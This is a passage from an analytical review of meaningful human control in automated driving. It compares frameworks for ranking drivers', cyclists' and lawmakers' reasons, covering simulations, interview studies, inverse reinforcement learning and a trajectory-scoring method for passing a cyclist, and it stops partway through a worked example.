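Under these rules the more distal reason prevails, but Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer the rules only as an example. They say this policy seems to favour safety and society's rules over individual freedom, and that a different policy could give more weight to the user's nearer reasons. They add that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should track. The scale can be used to sort reasons, but a designer or lawmaker still has to decide which ones take priority.

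Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate the rules with two invented drivers. Lucy is driving herself home in dense fog when her car cuts the engine and swerves around a wreck she has not seen. The car overrides her intention to drive straight on because it conflicts with her plan to get home safely. John reaches the same wreck with his autopilot on. He knows he ought to stop and help, but he is tired and presses the accelerator. The car disconnects the wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to put on his safety vest, because the legal duty to rescue is more distal than his plan to go home. Most readers will probably accept the car's intervention in Lucy's case but hesitate over John's, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not necessarily advocating cars like his.

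They also consider the objection that no car in the near future will be able to recognise reasons and notice when they conflict. They answer that the whole traffic system has to respond to reasons, so people or well-designed equipment can do the recognising. This works for foreseeable reasons, such as the need to slow down outside a school, but less well for conflicts that arise on the spot between particular people.

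### From an ordering to a control system

*A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving* (Calvert and Mecacci, 2020) tries to turn these ideas into something a vehicle could compute. It divides tracking into a list of agents, from the driver to society, and the reasons each may hold, from operational ones to norms and regulations. It divides tracing into knowledge, capacity and moral awareness. The paper then uses a few of these parts to simulate a level 4 car overtaking a cyclist.

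The cyclist rides at 4 metres per second and weaves from side to side. The car would like to travel at 12 metres per second, on a two-way urban road with just enough space to pass. It has 60 seconds to do so and meets the cyclist 200 times. At each moment the software computes four numbers:

- *S*, for safety, rises with the car's distance from the cyclist and from the centre line, and falls with its speed.
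- *D*, for duration, says how well the car is serving the occupant's wish for a short trip, and falls the longer the car is stuck.
- *K*, for knowledge, grows with the number of cyclists the car has met.
- *C*, for capacity, shrinks with the share of those encounters that went badly.

The car pulls out when

2 × *K* × *C* × *S* > *D*

where the 2 only balances the two sides. Once it has pulled out it does not reconsider, so the cyclist sometimes weaves into its path. The software counts this as a bad experience and aims for a slightly wider gap in future. Calvert and Mecacci define the degree of meaningful human control as tracking (*S* + *D*) plus tracing (*K* × *C*). Over the 200 encounters bad experiences became rarer and this total rose.

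Under the inequality, the car accepts a tighter squeeze past the cyclist the longer it has been waiting, because *D* falls over time and lowers the safety score, *S*, that it needs before pulling out. At the car's preferred speed, with *K* and *C* both at 1, *S* has to exceed 0.5 after one unit of time but only 0.3 after eight. This models an impatient driver fairly well, but it departs from the two rules, under which no amount of delay can outweigh a more distal reason.

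Following the rules here would have been worse, because they would let the occupant's hurry override the cyclist's safety. The rules favor more distal reasons, and Calvert and Mecacci classify a short trip as a strategic reason, which is more distal than a tactical reason such as safety. Not hurting people could instead be classified as a value, at the most distal end of the scale, and Calvert and Mecacci do describe their safety reason as a general moral intention. But if designers can move a reason along the scale by describing it differently, its position cannot determine how much it matters.

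As printed, the formula for *S* gives zero at 12 metres per second unless the gaps to the cyclist and the centre line are around 12 metres each, but the simulated strip of road is 1.2 metres wide. A car using that formula would never overtake. The simulated car does overtake, so the printed equation or its units must differ from what Calvert and Mecacci ran.

They acknowledge that the formulas and parameter values are largely arbitrary, and they know of no evidence for or against adding tracking to tracing or giving the two equal weight. But their reasoning elsewhere suggests multiplying the two. They multiply *K* by *C* because knowledge is useless to someone with no capacity to drive, and tracking and tracing are likewise both necessary for meaningful human control. If the two are added, responsive driving can make up for nobody understanding the car.

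The simulation's most important limitation for the commuter's case is that it omits laws, norms and values, which were too complex to include. The simulated road therefore has a centre line but no ban on crossing it, and the model cannot represent a double yellow line. The simulation does show that software can trade one human reason against another, but it doesn't test this for reasons at the far end of the scale, where most of the disagreement lies.

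### Four hard cases

When a driver presses the accelerator to speed, this conflicts with the speed limit, which is more distal, so under the two rules the car refuses. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses a milder case, a passenger who doesn't mind going slightly over the limit. He thinks the car should take account of the passenger's habits and also obey traffic law, and he counts resolving such conflicts among the main difficulties of tracking. Calvert and Mecacci remark that a society might allow more freedom to someone rushing to the emergency room than to someone rushing to work. The rules can accommodate this, because saving a life is a value more distal than the speed limit. But both drivers press the accelerator equally hard, so the car would have to ask why they are speeding and decide whether to believe the answer.

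A driver heading home on the motorway may suddenly jerk the wheel, contradicting her own plan. If she has sneezed, the car should resist, as Lucy's did. If she has seen a motorcyclist that the sensors missed, resisting could kill someone. Or she may have decided to turn off and buy milk. People stick to their plans only to some extent, and an abrupt movement can be the first sign that someone has dropped one. A sensible design would override her only when the car's sensors show a definite collision ahead, as in Lucy's case, and otherwise obey. The decision then depends on how good the car's evidence is, which the proximity scale does not measure.

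An occupant can normally sleep in a level 4 car. She has chosen a destination and presumably wants to arrive unhurt, but other people's reasons determine how the car drives there. The car can't ask her whether she would rather be late than cross a solid line, so the developer or the legislator has to answer for her. At level 2, a sleeping driver is an emergency. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio discuss a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a lorry crossing its path. The driver had not touched the controls for a long time. The car responded to his intention to let it drive, but he also intended to arrive safely, and the car could not detect that he was in no position to help it do so. They suggest that such a car should gradually slow down and stop in the emergency lane. On their account, this added automation would give the driver more control, because the car would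 also respond to his intention to arrive safely.

The impatient commuter intends to overtake the cyclist now, which serves her plan to be on time. Her intention conflicts with the law, so under the two rules the car stays behind the cyclist even if the road is clear. If a designer put the danger at the far end of the scale instead of the legislators' rule, the car would overtake when the road was visibly clear. Suryana and colleagues would allow limited departures from the law, so they need either that version or a different pair of rules.

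The commuter's case also raises a problem unrelated to the law, which is how far behind the cyclist the car should stay while it waits to pass. The commuter wants it close, ready to pass when the line ends, and the cyclist wants it well back. Both reasons are proximal, and the scale does not rank people, so a designer would need another method, such as giving each person's reason a numerical weight. Kozlovski doubts that weighing always helps. He argues that reasons may not single out one best course of action even after they are compared, and that work on meaningful human control has hardly discussed this possibility.

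A reason's distance from the act is also a poor guide to its importance. The commuter's ambition to do well in her profession is more distal than her intention to give the cyclist an extra half-metre, so if those were the only two reasons, the first rule would put her career ahead of the extra space. The rules usually give decent results because some law or value against endangering people is more distal still. Where the law is vague or missing, as it often is about courtesy, the rules could put her ambition first.

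### Several drivers in one platoon

Truck platooning raises the question of whose reasons count among licensed drivers. In a platoon, trucks follow one another closely under automated control, and the lead truck sets the speed and the route. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2018), in *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning*, consider trucks 0.3 seconds apart. At that distance the following drivers see little but the trailer ahead and can't react in time to an emergency, though they are supposed to monitor the system.

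In one thought experiment, a platoon is carrying cargo from Eindhoven to Rotterdam. The lead driver has had bad experiences with the signposted exit and decides to take the next one, but he tells nobody because he is afraid of losing face. Some of the following drivers notice, take the wheel and leave at the correct exit. The others stay with the leader and end up stranded in a provincial town. The company's boss fires everyone who arrives late, arguing that each of them had a steering wheel and could have turned it.

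Calvert and colleagues think the boss has misunderstood control. Every truck responded to its own driver's proximal reasons, since it turned when the driver turned the wheel. But each following truck, left to itself, responded to the leader's plan, not to its own driver's plan to reach Rotterdam. Even the drivers who got there were not in meaningful control, because their trucks would have taken them the wrong way if they had not happened to notice in time. The leader was the only driver whose proximal and distal reasons both shaped what the platoon did.

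They propose that each truck follow the leader only while the leader's reasons are compatible with its own driver's. When they diverge, the truck switches to its own driver's reasons and, in the story, takes the exit by itself. They conclude that designers should make every part of the system respond to as many relevant reasons as possible, and should make those reasons available to it. Part of the problem was that the leader hadn't shared its plans, so the other trucks couldn't compare them with their own drivers' plans.

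The two-rule ordering would not have produced this remedy, because the leader's plan to avoid the exit and the followers' plan to take it are about equally distal. The remedy instead has each truck follow its own driver's plan. That seems right for choosing a route but would be dangerous in an emergency, so Calvert and colleagues argue that the leader should be responsible for evading sudden hazards, which only the leader can see. The remedy also assumes that the followers' plan is a good one. If the leader had skipped the exit because of a crash on the slip road, a truck that followed its own driver's plan would have driven into the queue.

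### What if reasons belong to nobody in particular?

Veluwenkamp is concerned with cases like this last one, and wants systems to track normative reasons rather than motives. The crash on the slip road is a reason to drive on, even if no following driver knows about it. He applies the point to the proximity scale. Strictly speaking, he says, the intentions, plans, goals, values and norms on it are not reasons, and people can form plans that their reasons do not support. He calls the scale very useful, but thinks engineers should fill it with proximal and distal *normative* reasons. It would be a mistake to equate motives with the near end and good reasons with the far end, because a driver can be wrong at either end. The belief that a turn leads to the motorway exit may be false, and so may the belief that making the turn will help the driver's career.

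His second argument affects the whole question of whose reasons count. Philosophers call a reason agent-relative if it essentially refers to the person who has it. If I should visit a woman because she is my mother, the reason is mine, and a stranger does not share it. A reason is agent-neutral if it applies to anyone, as when the visit is worth making simply because it would produce a certain amount of happiness. Classical utilitarians hold that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. Veluwenkamp argues that meaningful human control, as its proponents first defended it, cannot be combined with such a view:

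1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. Its proponents give tracking an important part in this, since they hold that the people whose reasons a system tracks are in control of it.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, no set of reasons belongs to the operator rather than the designer, so tracking can't pick out either of them.

Proponents could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but they would then have to reject many versions of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter. They could let systems track motives, which always belong to someone, but they could then no longer rely on theories of individual responsibility, which concern the capacity to act on good reasons. Veluwenkamp prefers a third option, in which tracking concerns only whether the system responds to the right reasons and facts, and tracing alone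 determines who is responsible.

His preferred option simplifies the cyclist case. The rider's safety counts against a close pass, whether the reason belongs to the rider, the commuter or the engineer. The car has to respond to the fact that a close pass endangers the rider, and a separate inquiry establishes who is responsible for the car. Even the meeting can count, as a reason against delay that has the same weight whoever is delayed.

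Some reasons still seem to belong to particular people, most obviously the commuter's reason for going to her destination. A car that tracked only what there is good reason to do might evaluate whether she ought to attend the meeting at all. Veluwenkamp could answer that her choice to go is itself a reason to take her there. That is plausible, but designers would then have to work out which of her wishes create reasons, and a wish to speed presumably does not.

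Kozlovski is less concerned that researchers use the word "reasons" for different things. He sees it as a convenient umbrella term for goals, plans, norms, intentions and values that lets designers in different fields use the same framework, and he leaves open whether tracking applies to motives, normative reasons or both. But he also says that a car might follow its passenger's instructions about where to go while ignoring her goal of causing a traffic jam by driving slowly in the left lane. Programming the car this way requires judging which of her wishes deserves a response, which narrows the gap between the two positions.

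### Mixed traffic as a problem of control

In 2023, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, with Simeon Calvert, a traffic researcher at Delft, examined the strategies that Nyholm and Smids had discussed for mixing human and automated driving. They argued that the drawbacks of these strategies all arise because moral control disappears or ends up with the wrong people. When developers make cars imitate human drivers, they decide which traffic laws the cars will break, though nobody elected them to. When authorities make people drive more like machines, road users can no longer interpret the rules for themselves. When a driver has to stay ready to take over, she can control the car but often lacks the time or attention to do it well.

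They would therefore start by asking who should control which part of the traffic system, and in what sense. Neither a driver nor a lawmaker has to be steering to have control. A city could in principle use traffic rules and road layout to control how cars behave around cyclists, as long as tracking and tracing both hold.

This approach gives cyclists and pedestrians a stronger claim than the proximity scale does. Mecacci and his co-authors point out that people outside the car did not choose to have automated vehicles around them, so it may be unfair to make them adapt, for example by wearing devices that warn them of traffic. They cite a European Commission expert group, which held that vehicles should adapt to vulnerable road users. But pedestrians who learn that automated cars always stop may step out in front of them. A passenger's wish to get home also counts in that situation, but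 the theory doesn't specify how much.

It does offer a fairly definite test for breaking a rule. Mecacci and his co-authors say human drivers may do so when they need to avoid a substantial risk and have no reasonable legal alternative, when the violation is no more serious than the risk requires, and when they are willing to explain themselves afterwards to an authority that can punish them. A driver who swerves over a solid line to avoid a collision passes this test. The commuter fails it because being late for a meeting is not a substantial risk. If she crosses the line anyway, she can be called to account, but a car that crosses it for her can't be. Mecacci and his co-authors also doubt that cars will, in the foreseeable future, have the moral sensitivity to judge when an exception is justified.

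The test is stricter than what many drivers do and what Suryana and colleagues would permit. It would keep the car behind the cyclist, and make the commuter late, until the line ended or legislators wrote an exception like the one in Britain's Highway Code. The commuter would know to complain to those legislators, who can be voted out.

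## Finding out which reasons drivers act on

Any method of settling conflicts between reasons needs a list of the reasons and some idea of how much each one matters to people. The commuter's wish to be on time is easy to guess, but a driver's reason for crossing a solid line is harder to guess. She may think the rule is pointless there, feel sorry for the cyclist, or be reacting to someone behind her flashing his headlights.

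Researchers can interview people, have them talk while they drive, offer them choices, show them recordings of other people's driving, or infer reasons from how people drive. Recorded driving gives evidence of drivers' motives, good and bad, while an interviewer can also ask which reasons ought to count. A developer who agrees with Veluwenkamp that vehicles should respond to good reasons can't just copy the motives behind recorded driving.

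### Interviewing specialists

The Delft study that supplied the cyclist case relied on interviews. According to the 2026 journal version, Suryana and colleagues approached 35 specialists in automated driving and interviewed the 18 who agreed. They started with their own professional networks, then asked interviewees to recommend others. Twelve of the 18 were academics and six worked in industry, in fields that included motion planning, ethics, psychology and law. The interviewer read each question aloud over a video call and didn't comment on the answers.

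The researchers first asked specialists what an automated vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre, which moral aspects it should consider, and how those might affect the plan. They split the answers into single statements and recorded for each the behaviour the specialist expected of the vehicle, the reason for it, whose reason it was, and its level, from moral to operational. For example, if a specialist says that the vehicle should slow down near pedestrians to keep them safe, slowing down is the behaviour and the pedestrians' safety is the reason. Where a specialist gave no reason, the researchers inferred one from the context, so some of the reasons may be the researchers' own.

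They grouped the reasons into thirteen categories.

| Category | What specialists wanted from the vehicle | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Rule compliance | Obey signals and signs; behave like a predictable good driver | Moral, tactical, operational |
| Social appropriateness | Drive courteously; avoid movements that feel threatening | Moral, tactical |
| Environmental impact | Keep traffic smooth to save fuel and cut emissions | Moral, strategic |
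| Fairness | Protect people equally, whatever their wealth; shield the vulnerable | Moral, strategic, tactical |
| Efficiency | Respect the wish to arrive sooner; avoid needless hesitation | Strategic, tactical |
| Acceptance | Drive so that people will trust and use the vehicle | Strategic, tactical |
| Cultural adaptation | Follow local customs, but not unsafe habits | Moral, strategic, tactical |
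| Safety | Pass and merge safely; leave more room when the view is blocked | All four |
| Interaction management | Predict what others will do; make the vehicle's next move clear | Moral, strategic, tactical |
| Comfort | Avoid harsh braking and needless yielding | Strategic, tactical |
| Continuous control | Monitor the surroundings all the time | Operational |
| Control transition | Warn the driver in good time before handing over | Operational |
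| Vigilance and readiness | Don't rely on the driver staying alert for long | Operational |

Some categories are more useful to a planner than others. To illustrate cultural adaptation, one specialist said that a Dutch cyclist usually rides on unless a pedestrian has clearly committed to crossing, but that people in California might think this improper. An engineer could use this difference to decide how readily a vehicle should yield in each place. Control transition is less useful because it describes how a system should work and has little bearing on whether to pass a cyclist.

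All thirteen categories had appeared by the fourteenth of the eighteen interviews, which the researchers take as a sign that the sample was large enough. But five of the categories (environmental impact, acceptance, continuous control, control transition, and vigilance and readiness) each rest on one specialist's remarks, so eighteen other interviewees might well have produced a somewhat different list. The researchers don't claim that theirs is exhaustive.

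They also measured how well coders agreed when assigning reasons to the four levels, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. One pair of coders reached 0.77 for the moral level, and another reached 0.62 for the tactical level. Kappa was only 0.11 to 0.22 for the strategic level and 0.00 to 0.18 for the operational level. The coders then resolved their differences by discussion. They also settled the thirteen categories by discussion, without measuring agreement on them.

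The low figures are a problem for Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's example rules, in which the more distal reason prevails. The commuter's wish to be on time is usually classified as a strategic reason. But if people who know the theory can barely agree on which reasons are strategic, two engineers applying the same rules could build cars that behave differently.

### What the vehicle will do and what it should do

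The interviewer then showed the video of the vehicle behind the cyclist and asked what everyone on the road would do next and why. The questions about the video did not ask what the vehicle *should* do. Some specialists gave their opinions on this anyway, and Suryana and colleagues kept these separate from the predictions.

Those who predicted that the vehicle would stay behind the cyclist mostly said that its makers had programmed it to obey traffic law or that passing would be unsafe. Those who predicted overtaking gave a wider range of reasons. Most of them expected the person in the car to take over, because she was late or because driving slowly on a road built for higher speeds would frustrate her. One British specialist expected the vehicle itself to pass, under the British exception for slow cyclists. The researchers counted taking over as a separate reason, which they categorized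 as control transition. But taking over is a way of passing the cyclist, and the driver's reason for doing it is her lateness or frustration.

Only one specialist, a researcher on the legal side of automated driving, said the vehicle should stay behind the cyclist. At least six said it should pass. They argued that a slow car disrupts traffic and so adds risk and emissions, that following for a long time tires the driver, and that a car close behind makes the cyclist uneasy. Nearly everyone put safety first, and those who favoured passing wanted the vehicle to leave the cyclist enough room. They thought the law normally applied but could be broken when doing so did more good and endangered nobody.

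The interviewer hadn't asked for these opinions, so the split of one against six counts only the drivers who volunteered a view and doesn't show how all eighteen would have voted. Their arguments are also less decisive than they look. If a car close behind upsets the cyclist, it can legally drop back.

The same person can answer differently when asked about a principle than when asked about a specific case. One specialist said early on that vehicles should follow traffic rules even where moral guidance is unclear, because the rules are a stable reference. When asked about the cyclist, however, the same specialist thought the vehicle should pass. An interviewer who asked only general questions would have concluded that the specialist firmly believed in following the rules.

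The interviewer also asked the specialists to rank the intentions of three people: the cyclist, who wants a safe buffer; the road policymaker, who put the line there for public safety; and the passenger, who wants to reach the office on time. Seventeen of the eighteen did so, and the other refused, saying that legal and safety obligations should decide the matter, whatever anyone prefers.

| Whose intention | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
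|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Road policymaker | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Passenger | 0 | 7 | 10 |

No specialist ranked the passenger first. The usual reason was that she is protected inside the car and stands to lose only time. Still, only a ten-to-seven majority put the policymaker's line ahead of her punctuality. The cyclist's high ranking doesn't settle what the car should do, because staying well behind gives the cyclist a buffer just as passing wide does.

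From these answers, Suryana and colleagues derived a principle that always puts the safety of the most vulnerable road users first. The vehicle obeys the law by default, but it may depart from it in a carefully limited way, without loss of safety, if strict obedience would endanger vulnerable people or harm collective interests, for example by causing discomfort or confusion. Any departure must serve the public and not only the people in the car. This is much looser than Mecacci and his co-authors' test, which requires a substantial risk. The commuter's meeting would not justify crossing the line, though the cyclist's unease and the queue behind might. An observer could not tell from the car's behaviour whether it crossed for those reasons or because its passenger was late.

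The specialists are also an unusual group because they know how developers program vehicles. Their predictions therefore partly reflect current software and reveal less about why drivers act as they do. Seven worked in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in Britain and one in Israel. (The paper describes participants from seven countries, but seven is the number of countries where the researchers approached people.) They all judged the same video but made different assumptions about the car and the law. Some had a level 2 car in mind, while those who assumed that nobody could take over brought up other reasons, such as emissions.

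Researchers have already put human reasons into the instructions for a vision-language model in the same scenario (*CARE-Drive*, 2026). If those reasons lean towards the views of Western specialists, a model that follows them will too.

### Asking drivers

Suryana and colleagues cite two studies in which researchers questioned drivers. Dreger, de Winter and Happee (2020) interviewed drivers about merging heavy goods vehicles onto motorways. Dubljević and colleagues (2023) studied professional drivers' views on the moral and social effects of automated vehicles, a topic that concerns automation more than the reasons behind a manoeuvre. The Delft group has also interviewed Tesla users, mainly about control and responsibility.

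The best way for an interviewer to learn ordinary drivers' reasons for passing a cyclist is to ask about a particular occasion, such as what they did the last time they were stuck behind one and what was happening. Their answers can reveal considerations that engineers might not have listed, such as a wave from the cyclist or the driver's embarrassment about the queue behind. But memories fade, and people may reshape them to justify what they did. A driver who illegally crossed a solid line, for example, has an incentive to remember the road as clearer than it was.

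Thinking aloud reduces the memory problem because the driver says what she notices and intends as she drives. A researcher can then tell whether she looked at the line before the opposite lane or never mentioned the line. The method suits the cyclist case because a driver waiting behind a cyclist has time to talk, unlike a driver reacting to a car that cuts in half a second away.

However, practised drivers do a lot without putting it into words. A driver who moves half a metre to the right without comment may still have a reason for doing so. Talking also takes attention, and a driver who knows a researcher is listening may drive more correctly than usual.

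In a choice experiment, drivers see situations and say what they would do in each. The researcher varies the wait, the distance to the nearest oncoming car, the width of the road and the line marking, and estimates how much each changes drivers' choices. The result could be, for example, the number of seconds a typical driver would wait before crossing a solid line.

The great advantage of an experiment is that the researcher controls what varies. On real roads, solid lines and poor views usually come together, so a driver who stays behind the line may be responding to the line, the poor view or both. In an experiment, the researcher can show drivers a solid line on a straight road and a dashed line just before a bend. The weakness is that participants face no real consequences, such as arriving late, being hooted at or being stopped by the police. They can also respond only to the factors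 the researcher included, so it makes sense to interview drivers before designing the experiment.

### Judging recorded manoeuvres

Researchers can also show recordings to people who were not in the car. In *DriCon* (2023), annotators watched videos of at most ten seconds and chose the three of fifteen listed factors that had most influenced the driving. At least three people judged each instance, and more than two-thirds of the annotators had driving skills. The annotators largely agreed with one another.

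Annotators can agree on a driver's reason and still be wrong, although their agreement suggests that the scene is easy to read. If a driver swerves because of a wasp in the car, every annotator may attribute the swerve to a parked van. A ten-second clip is also too short to show that a driver has been stuck behind a cyclist for several minutes, which may be the main reason she pulls out.

Onlookers can judge whether a manoeuvre was acceptable more reliably than they can judge the driver's reasons, because they don't need to know what the driver was thinking. *DriveJudge* (2026) contains such judgements. In an example close to the cyclist case, the annotations label it reasonable for a vehicle to move left across a double yellow line because a truck has stopped in front of it. They label it unreasonable to drive in the opposite lane for too long or to run a red light.

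The truck example shows that a sensible label need not follow the road markings. Someone could consistently approve of crossing the line to pass a stopped truck but object to crossing it to pass a cyclist, because a vehicle behind the truck may have no other way forward, while one behind the cyclist is still moving and will eventually reach the end of the line. A researcher can't tell from the label alone whether the judge was thinking of the obstruction, the length of time in the wrong lane or the empty road. The researcher would have to ask, or show the same scene with one thing changed.

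Forced choices can also make annotators report preferences they don't have. *DriveJudge* includes many pairs of trajectories that are equally safe and differ only trivially, such as creeping forward or standing still. Making people choose between them adds noise to the data, and a planner trained on the choices may learn a distinction that no driver cares about. As Kozlovski points out, reasons may not single out one best action, so annotators should be able to answer that both are fine.

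Human judgement is slow and expensive, so some researchers automate it. *StyleDrive* (2025) labels driving style in nearly 30,000 scenarios, using rules about the vehicle's motion and a vision-language model that interprets the scene. This makes a large dataset affordable. But the motion rules describe how someone drove, not why, and the model can only infer a driver's preferences as an onlooker would. If the model tends to interpret any firm overtaking manoeuvre as impatience, the dataset will attribute impatience to thousands of drivers who may not have felt it.

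### Inferring reasons from driving

Researchers don't need to ask drivers for their reasons if they can work them out from the driving itself. *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios* (2019) divides driver models into three groups: those that follow if-then rules or fixed formulas, those trained on large amounts of data, and utility-driven models, which represent a driver as weighing factors such as delay and risk. Each term in a utility-driven model has a meaning, so a reader can interpret it as a reason.

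Engineers commonly find the weights for these models by inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward and the software learns behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. For driving, it works roughly like this:

1. The engineer lists the features that might matter, such as delay, distance from the cyclist and crossing the line.
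2. Software generates other manoeuvres that the driver could have made and measures the same features for each.
3. The engineer assumes that the driver prefers manoeuvres with a low total cost, where the cost is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights.
4. The software adjusts the weights until the manoeuvres that drivers actually made come out as more probable than the alternatives.

Engineers often assume that a manoeuvre's probability falls exponentially with its cost, which allows for drivers who don't always choose the best option.

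Suppose a driver is behind a cyclist on a clear road, and the solid line continues for another 30 seconds at the cyclist's pace. She crosses the line and passes with plenty of room, though she could have stayed behind or squeezed past without leaving her lane. Let *d* be her weight on each second of delay, *g* her weight on passing too close, and *l* her weight on crossing the line. If passing takes no extra time, the penalty is 30 × *d* for staying behind, *g* for squeezing past, and *l* for crossing the line. We can infer from her choice only that *l* is smaller than both 30 × *d* and *g*, so drivers with different weights could make the same choice.

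| | Driver A | Driver B | Driver C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on each second of delay (*d*) | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Weight on a close pass (*g*) | 50 | 500 | 200 |
| Weight on crossing the line (*l*) | 40 | 5 | 100 |
| Cost of staying behind for 30 seconds | 60 | 30 | 120 |
| Cost of squeezing past | 50 | 500 | 200 |
| Cost of crossing the line | **40** | **5** | **100** |

All three drivers cross the line, but they weigh the reasons very differently. Driver A would wait 25 seconds to avoid passing the cyclist closely and 20 seconds to avoid crossing the line. Driver B would wait 500 seconds to avoid the close pass but only 5 to avoid crossing the line. Driver C would wait 25 seconds to avoid crossing the line, the longest of the three. Under the exponential formula, each set of weights gives crossing a probability above 99.99%, so fitting weights to this one manoeuvre can't distinguish the drivers.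 Multiplying all of a driver's weights by ten would not change her preferred manoeuvre either.

In other situations, the drivers do behave differently. If the line ends in 10 seconds, A and C wait, while B still crosses. If a row of lorries fills the opposite lane for 30 seconds, B and C wait, but A squeezes past the cyclist. If an engineer had copied A's weights after watching her give the cyclist plenty of room, the car would pass too close when the opposite lane was full.

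More recordings help if they contain the right variety. Recordings of real traffic often don't, because solid lines and poor views tend to occur together. Recordings can also omit a driver's actual reason. If the cyclist waved the driver past and nobody listed waving as a feature, the software will attribute the driver's manoeuvre to the features it does have, perhaps by overestimating the driver's impatience. *A Data-Driven Autonomous Driving System for Overtaking Bicyclists* (Lin, Bao and colleagues, 2024) starts from data on drivers passing cyclists, but a team that does this still has to decide what to record about each pass.

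Drivers also differ, and a single set of weights fitted to A, B and C together might describe none of them. *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference* (2020) instead fits a range of cost functions to human driving, which fell into three clusters. To check whether the clusters were meaningful, the researchers showed people with a technical background in automated driving 60 videos generated from the learned cost functions and asked them to describe the driver's preference. If the descriptions match, the weights produce a style that people recognise. But A, B and C would all look the same in a video of a generous pass on a clear road, so the test can tell them apart only if the videos include situations in which their choices differ.

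Methods that assume drivers weigh risks consistently can also mistake their reasons. The 2019 paper on interpretable modelling reports that drivers depart systematically from expected-utility theory, in which people multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, and that this is especially noticeable when drivers interact. The paper uses cumulative prospect theory, a model from psychology and economics in which people tend to overweight small probabilities and losses. Suppose a driver treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hidden oncoming car as though it were 1 in 100. Software that assumes she judges the odds correctly will overestimate her aversion to a collision tenfold. A car using that estimate would drive as she does on this road, but far too cautiously where the risk is larger and she judges it accurately.

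Weights may also change with the situation. In his doctoral thesis, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) argues from the interviews with specialists that human reasons depend on context and do not behave like fixed values or isolated cost terms. Driver B may care little about a solid line on a straight road and a great deal about one just before a bend. An engineer can represent this by adding the length of road in view as a feature that changes the weight on the line, but only if someone has thought of it. Interviews are useful for finding such features, while driving data or choice experiments are better for estimating how much they matter.

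Even a perfect estimate would describe only what drivers are inclined to do. Driver A's willingness to squeeze past a cyclist appears as a weight of 50 on close passes, but the calculation doesn't show that a car shouldn't copy that weight.

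## Turning reasons into scores a motion planner can use

A human reason can influence a motion planner's choice only by changing the total scores it compares or by ruling out some trajectories beforehand. Fitting weights to recorded driving changes these scores, but it reproduces drivers' inclinations, good and bad. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Human-Reason-Based Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles*, propose rating each trajectory separately for every person with a stake in it and then combining the ratings. They tried this on a scenario adapted from a real incident, in which a Tesla running Full Self-Driving Beta stayed behind a cyclist on a no-passing road while a human driver ahead overtook illegally.

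The method does not change the rest of the driving software. The planner produces several trajectories, a scoring module rates them, and the planner sends the highest-rated one to the controller.

### From three people's reasons to one number

The method has six steps.

1. List the people whose reasons should count.
2. Write each reason as a function that takes the vehicle's position and surroundings at one moment and returns a reason score from 0 (wholly dissatisfied) to 1 (wholly satisfied).
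3. Average that score over all the moments of the trajectory. If a person has several reasons, combine the averages into one number for that person.
4. Give each person a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. Multiply each person's number by their weight and add the results.
5. Multiply the sum by a balance term, which is 1 when everyone has their ideal weight (normally an equal share) and 0 when anyone's weight is 0.
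6. Choose the trajectory with the highest result.

With three people, the score of a trajectory is therefore

*B* × (*w*₁ × *F*₁ + *w*₂ × *F*₂ + *w*₃ × *F*₃)

where *B* is the balance term, the *w*s are the weights and the *F*s are the three people's averages.

In the cyclist scenario, the three people are the lawmaker, the driver and the cyclist. Each score stays at 1 up to a threshold and then decays exponentially. The thresholds in the table come from a companion paper, *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), which makes a vehicle replan when scores fall.

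| Reason | The score is 1 when | Otherwise the score is |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmaker: lane rules | the car is on its own side of the line | e^(−0.2 × metres over the line) |
| Driver: efficiency | the car is more than 12 m from the cyclist, or has spent less than 10 s within 12 m | e^(−0.2 × seconds beyond 10) |
| Cyclist: safety | the car is more than 8 m away | e^(−0.2 × metres short of 8) |
| Cyclist: comfort | the car is more than 8 m away, or has spent less than 5 s within 8 m | e^(−0.2 × seconds beyond 5) |

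The cyclist's score is the safety score multiplied by the comfort score.

Suryana and colleagues use the constant 0.2 throughout, so each metre or second past a threshold lowers a score by about 18%. Even before anyone chooses weights, one metre into the opposite lane lowers the lawmaker's score as much as one extra second of waiting lowers the driver's. Equal weights therefore don't treat the three people's concerns equally, because the functions already determine how quickly each person becomes dissatisfied.

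The model's lawmaker score is very lenient. It falls to 0.7, the lowest acceptable value in the companion paper, only when the car is about 1.8 metres over the line. The simulated lanes are 3.5 metres wide, so a car travelling down the middle of the opposite lane is 1.75 metres over and still scores just above 0.70. Even at the far edge of the road it scores 0.50. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that someone such as a police officer may regard compliance as all or nothing.

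The companion paper bases its thresholds on studies of cyclists and drivers, including a field test in which cyclists sped up and kept less distance to the side when a vehicle followed them for a long time. It justifies the exponential shape by citing the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who found that people overweight small probabilities. Their finding is about probabilities, so it gives little reason to expect the same curve for distances on the road. Suryana and colleagues present the equations as a representative model that engineers can adjust.

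### A worked example

Suppose the car comes up behind the cyclist and the planner compares four options over the next ten seconds, calculating the scores once a second. The options are invented, but the functions come from the table.

- **Close pass:** the car leaves the cyclist 1 metre and goes 0.3 metres over the line.
- **Wide pass:** the car leaves 2.5 metres and goes 1.8 metres over the line.
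- **Close following:** the car stays 6 metres behind.
- **Distant following:** the car stays 13 metres behind.

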